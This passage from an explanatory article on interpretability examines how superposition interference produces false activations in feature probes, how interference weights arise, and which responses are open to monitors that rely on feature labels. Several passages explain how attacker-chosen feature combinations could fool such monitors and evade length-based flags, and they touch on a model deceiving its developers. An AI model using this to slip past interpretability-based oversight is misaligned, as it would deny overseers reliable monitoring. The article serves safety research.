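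They describe two versions of this guarantee. The stronger one would strictly limit the effect of every component left out. The weaker one is probabilistic, and they think it is reasonably achievable. The difference matters to someone relying on a label because only the stronger version would cover inputs that an attacker has chosen.

The paper is a research plan and reports no such guarantee for any network. Greenspan and colleagues propose to build a toy model of how features combine at different scales and a general tool for extracting such features from real models, much as the toy models of superposition led to sparse autoencoders. They don't know yet which notion of scale suits a neural network, which of the physicists' methods will transfer, or whether the tool would need too much compute for the largest models. They also expect that guarantees proved in ideal cases may weaken in realistic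 ones.

One of the failures Greenspan and colleagues warn about closely resembles interference. Physicists call a quantity dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks as the description becomes coarser but still affects the large-scale result. Similarly, ignoring any one of the six small overlaps in the Hebrew example is harmless, but ignoring all six is not. Greenspan and colleagues suggest testing that changes to the discarded components have little effect, but random changes would almost never reveal a harmful combination like this.

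## Deciding whether a false activation matters

Nobody can yet prove that the label on a language model's feature holds on every input, so anyone who relies on one needs to know what harm a false activation could do. When the Hebrew detector activates on the English web page, the model may still process the page as ordinary English. Someone using the detector to count Hebrew documents then gets a wrong count, but the model behaves as it should. Or the model's later layers may respond to the interference as they would to Hebrew, making Hebrew words more likely to come next.

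The probe and the model can give different results because they may use different readouts. A researcher chooses the probe's direction and threshold, while the model's later layers have their own weights and biases.

### Removing the interference and measuring the output

An intervention can show which kind of harm has occurred. The researcher runs the model on the page twice, and in the second run subtracts 0.6 times the Hebrew direction from the activation vector. This lowers the Hebrew readout from 0.6 to zero but lowers the readouts of the six properties on the page by only 0.06 each, so a change in the output probably comes from the Hebrew readout.

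*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of such interventions by summing the probabilities of all next tokens associated with a feature, before and after the change. For the Hebrew feature, these would be the tokens in Hebrew script. If their total probability stays the same, the interference wasn't promoting Hebrew words. It could still affect the model in other ways, such as by making it offer a translation, so the researcher should also compare the rest of the output.

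The test needs two controls. The first removes the Hebrew direction from real Hebrew text. If the output doesn't change there either, the model may not use this direction, and even a correct activation reveals little about the model's behaviour. The second subtracts random vectors of the same length from the English page, which shows how much a random change of that size affects the output.

A readout can be accurate even if the model never uses it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for every pair of features, a linear readout from a wide enough layer with random weights can show whether both are active. A probe could therefore detect "Hebrew and legal text" in a model that never uses the combination. For this reason, Shi and colleagues treat a successful probe as weak evidence about a model's computation. Stronger claims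 require intervening on the model and measuring a change in its behaviour.

A model can also give a wrong answer when a probe of its activations gives the right one. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), models had to judge whether a letter matched a target earlier in a sequence. They often accepted lures, which match a different item. A linear probe separated matches from lures far better than the models' own answers did, and it correctly classified most of the lures that the models had accepted. Removing the interference from other items reduced the false alarm rate from about 0.2–0.3 to about 0.1, while the rate of correct matches barely changed. This is good evidence that models can act on interference, although the experiment doesn't establish that superposition caused the interference.

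### How a network could clean up interference

A model may ignore a false activation because a later layer removes the interference before using the result. Hänni and colleagues designed a layer that does this for features that are either on or off:

1. It reads every feature with a linear readout, including any interference.
2. It adds each readout, with a random plus or minus sign, to a small random set of neurons assigned to that feature.
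3. It rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

If one active feature writes to a neuron, the correct value is 1 or −1. Interference might change a 1 to 1.2, and rounding changes it back to 1. This works while the error is below one third and no more than two active features share the neuron. Hänni and colleagues prove that alternating layers that round in this way with layers that compute new features can keep errors small from layer to layer, even in very deep networks, for all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

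*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a similar method, which expands the activations to one value per feature, compresses them again and applies thresholds to remove the remaining errors. The network never needs a neuron for every feature, because the matrices for the expansion and the next compression can be multiplied in advance into a single matrix of the layer's own width. The result is exact when at most two features are active.

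These proofs don't apply to networks like the running example, which has 4,096 dimensions and a million features, 100 of them active at once. In Hänni and colleagues' design, each feature would write to about six neurons, and each neuron would receive about 1,560 readouts. Each readout typically has an error of 0.156, so with random signs the errors would add up to about 6, far more than the one third that rounding can correct. The width in Adler and Shavit's proof grows by a factor of about k2ᵏ log N when k features are active, which exceeds 10³⁰ for k = 100.

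Mathematicians chose the weights in both constructions, so these show what a network could do but not what training produces. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small trained networks, but that technique routes the inputs of a computation to shared neurons and doesn't itself correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence of error correction from experiments on GPT-2 Small, in which small changes to the activations barely changed the output.

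Researchers also disagree about whether trained toy networks compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) argues that one well-known example does not. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that networks do when training penalises the fourth power of each error, which gives large errors more weight. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model that computes pairs of features, whereas the two mathematical constructions are sparse.

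Even a working clean-up layer can make a large error worse. The rounding function of Hänni and colleagues turns 0.3 into 0 but 0.7 into 1. If the Hebrew readout of 0.6 is the only input to its neurons, they raise it to 0.8. A readout above two thirds would become 1, the same as a real feature at full strength.

### Interference weights

Interference also affects the connections between features. A virtual weight measures how strongly one feature influences another in a later layer. A researcher can calculate it by multiplying the first feature's direction, the model's weights in between and the later feature's readout direction. Some virtual weights are part of a computation the model learned in training, while others exist only because the features share dimensions. Olah and colleagues call the second kind interference weights, and in a July 2025 note they study how to tell the two kinds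 apart.

The toy model has 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature is active on 2% of inputs. The network only has to reproduce its input, so the useful virtual weights are the 100, out of 10,000, that connect a feature to itself. The other 9,900 connect different features.

Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random seed and compared each virtual weight in the two networks. The real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They deliberately undertrained these networks because the weights then looked more like those of a language model. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more regular but still differed between the networks.

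The note gives two main definitions of an interference weight. The first is the difference between the actual weight and the ideal one, which the network would have if it didn't need to compress its features. The second is any weight that can be removed without increasing the loss.

These definitions can give different results. Suppose a feature's weight to itself is 0.9 and the ideal is 1. Under the first definition, the missing 0.1 is interference, while under the second, the whole weight is real because removing it would increase the loss. The results also differ for the word-list networks of Prieto and colleagues, where overlaps between related words help the network reconstruct those words. The overlaps are interference under the first definition but useful weights under the second.

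Applying either definition to every weight is too expensive for a large model, since two layers with a million features each have a trillion virtual weights between them. Olah and colleagues therefore tested four cheaper signs that a weight is real:

- It is large.
- It has a large average effect on its target.
- It has a large effect on targets that are themselves strongly active.
- It often has some effect.

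They compared these with the weights whose removal increased the loss by more than 0.0001. The heuristics looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they preserved than by how many real weights they found. Size alone is unlikely to be enough to separate real weights from interference, because the two overlapped in size in a more complicated toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a mask that ranks a network's components by how much the network's output depends on them. This method ranked first on a public benchmark for finding the components behind a language model's answers, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a method can separate real weights from interference.

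Olah and colleagues ask readers to have low confidence in everything in the note. The later study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) provides firmer evidence from a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" increases the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only worsen the model's predictions after "IN", but it does little damage because other parts of the model keep the score of "utions" low.

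Most interference weights matter very little on familiar text. The model has about 331 million virtual weights, and removing the 70% with the least effect on its output raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. In a random sample of weights, the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones.

### Can alignment research ignore them?

Olah and colleagues suggest that we can mostly ignore interference weights, the accidental connections between features that superposition creates. These weights don't improve the loss, so they should largely disappear if every feature had its own dimension and training continued. The real weights should matter most to alignment researchers who want to know what a model has learned to do. Accidental connections also seem unlikely to produce something as coordinated as a plan to deceive the model's developers.

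They think the claim is quite likely true, or at least points in the right direction, but say it needs serious scrutiny. They also think it may determine whether researchers can ever understand a whole model from its weights.

Under the second definition, the model gains nothing from interference weights because any weight that helps counts as real. But this says nothing about what the remaining weights do on other inputs. An accidental connection still changes the output, and a measurement on training text can miss this completely. Turner and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a single connection on the loss. If the connection adds a to the score of a wrong token with probability p, removing it changes the loss by

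ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−a)))

Suppose a is 3. On ordinary text, where other parts of the model keep p at 0.1%, removing the connection lowers the loss by less than 0.001. On an unusual input where those parts fail and p is 50%, removing it lowers the loss by 0.64 and cuts the token's probability to about 5%. Training creates little pressure to correct such a connection if the training data contains no inputs where those other parts fail.

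Attackers can look for these inputs, and Wilkinson and Anley showed that a combination of ordinary features is sometimes enough. Optimisation can also select accidental effects without anyone intending it. Suppose such an effect appears in one output in 10,000, and an automatic scorer happens to rate outputs with it above all others. If a developer generates 1,000 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of getting the effect rises to almost 10%. Further training on the chosen outputs could then strengthen the connection behind the effect until it becomes a real weight.

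Interference may also be less random than the toy networks suggest. Gong and colleagues found counterintuitive patterns of interference shared by two small models, and used them to design interventions that predictably changed the behaviour of larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This is hard to explain if each model has its own accidental connections. But the patterns might be learned associations that people don't understand, and so count as real weights under the second definition. Either way, a researcher who discards every connection that makes no sense could lose some that affect behaviour.

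The case for ignoring interference is strong for ordinary text and much weaker for inputs chosen by an attacker or an optimiser. The best test would be to remove the interference weights from a model with a known harmful behaviour, then run it on unusual inputs, including attacks and long tasks. If the behaviour persisted, its cause would probably lie in the real weights. If it disappeared while the model kept its ordinary abilities, interference would matter for alignment. Researchers could also track individual interference weights through further training to see whether any become useful. Turner and colleagues measured their pruned model only on held-out text from the training collection, so their results don't show whether interference weights cause harmful behaviour on unusual inputs or become useful with more training.

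### Choosing a response

Someone relying on a feature has to act before researchers settle this. They have at least five options, all of which change only what the observer concludes, not the model. If the intervention shows that the interference affects the model's behaviour, correcting the readout could hide the cause of that behaviour. A monitor meant to predict the model's behaviour should then report the activation, even though the concept is absent.

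The simplest option is to raise the threshold. In the running example, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 removes nearly all the false activations on ordinary inputs, but the readout then misses almost every feature at half strength. A higher threshold also gives little protection against combinations that an attacker chooses.

A sparse decoder can attribute the Hebrew readout to the six properties, but it takes far more computation than a probe. For Gemma-2-2B and a dictionary of 16,384 directions, a hundred steps of per-input inference need about 7.5 billion multiplications per token, roughly three times as many as running the model. The result also depends on what the dictionary contains. If the dictionary has none of the six properties and nothing similar, the decoder has only the Hebrew direction to explain the readout of 0.6. With the same penalty of 0.1 as before, it gives Hebrew a strength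 of 0.5.

Flagging inputs with unusually many active features takes little computation, because the length of the activation vector indicates reasonably well how many features are active. In the earlier example, where 1% of inputs have 400 active features and the rest have 100, setting aside that 1% removes nearly all the false activations at a threshold of 0.8. But those inputs then need some other check, and they may be the ones where the monitor was most needed. An attacker who uses the hundred most harmful features would also escape the flag, because those features make the vector only slightly longer than usual.

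Requiring a second signal helps most if its errors are independent of the first signal's errors. Two independent readouts that each activate falsely on 7 inputs in 10,000 would both do so on about one input in two million. But if each independently misses half of the weak cases, requiring both to activate misses three quarters of them. Two probes on neighbouring layers are unlikely to be independent, because much of the same interference reaches both. If the second probe repeats a tenth of the first one's false activations, the combined rate is 7 in 100,000. For Hebrew, checking the text for Hebrew characters avoids this problem, but a concept such as deception has no equally simple test.

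The last option is to limit the claim to the kinds of input tested. A researcher might say that the Hebrew label has a false activation rate of at most 3 in a million on English web pages, and make no claim about other text. This takes no extra computation, but someone has to check whether each new input belongs to a tested kind. If an input doesn't, the user has to do without the label or do more testing.
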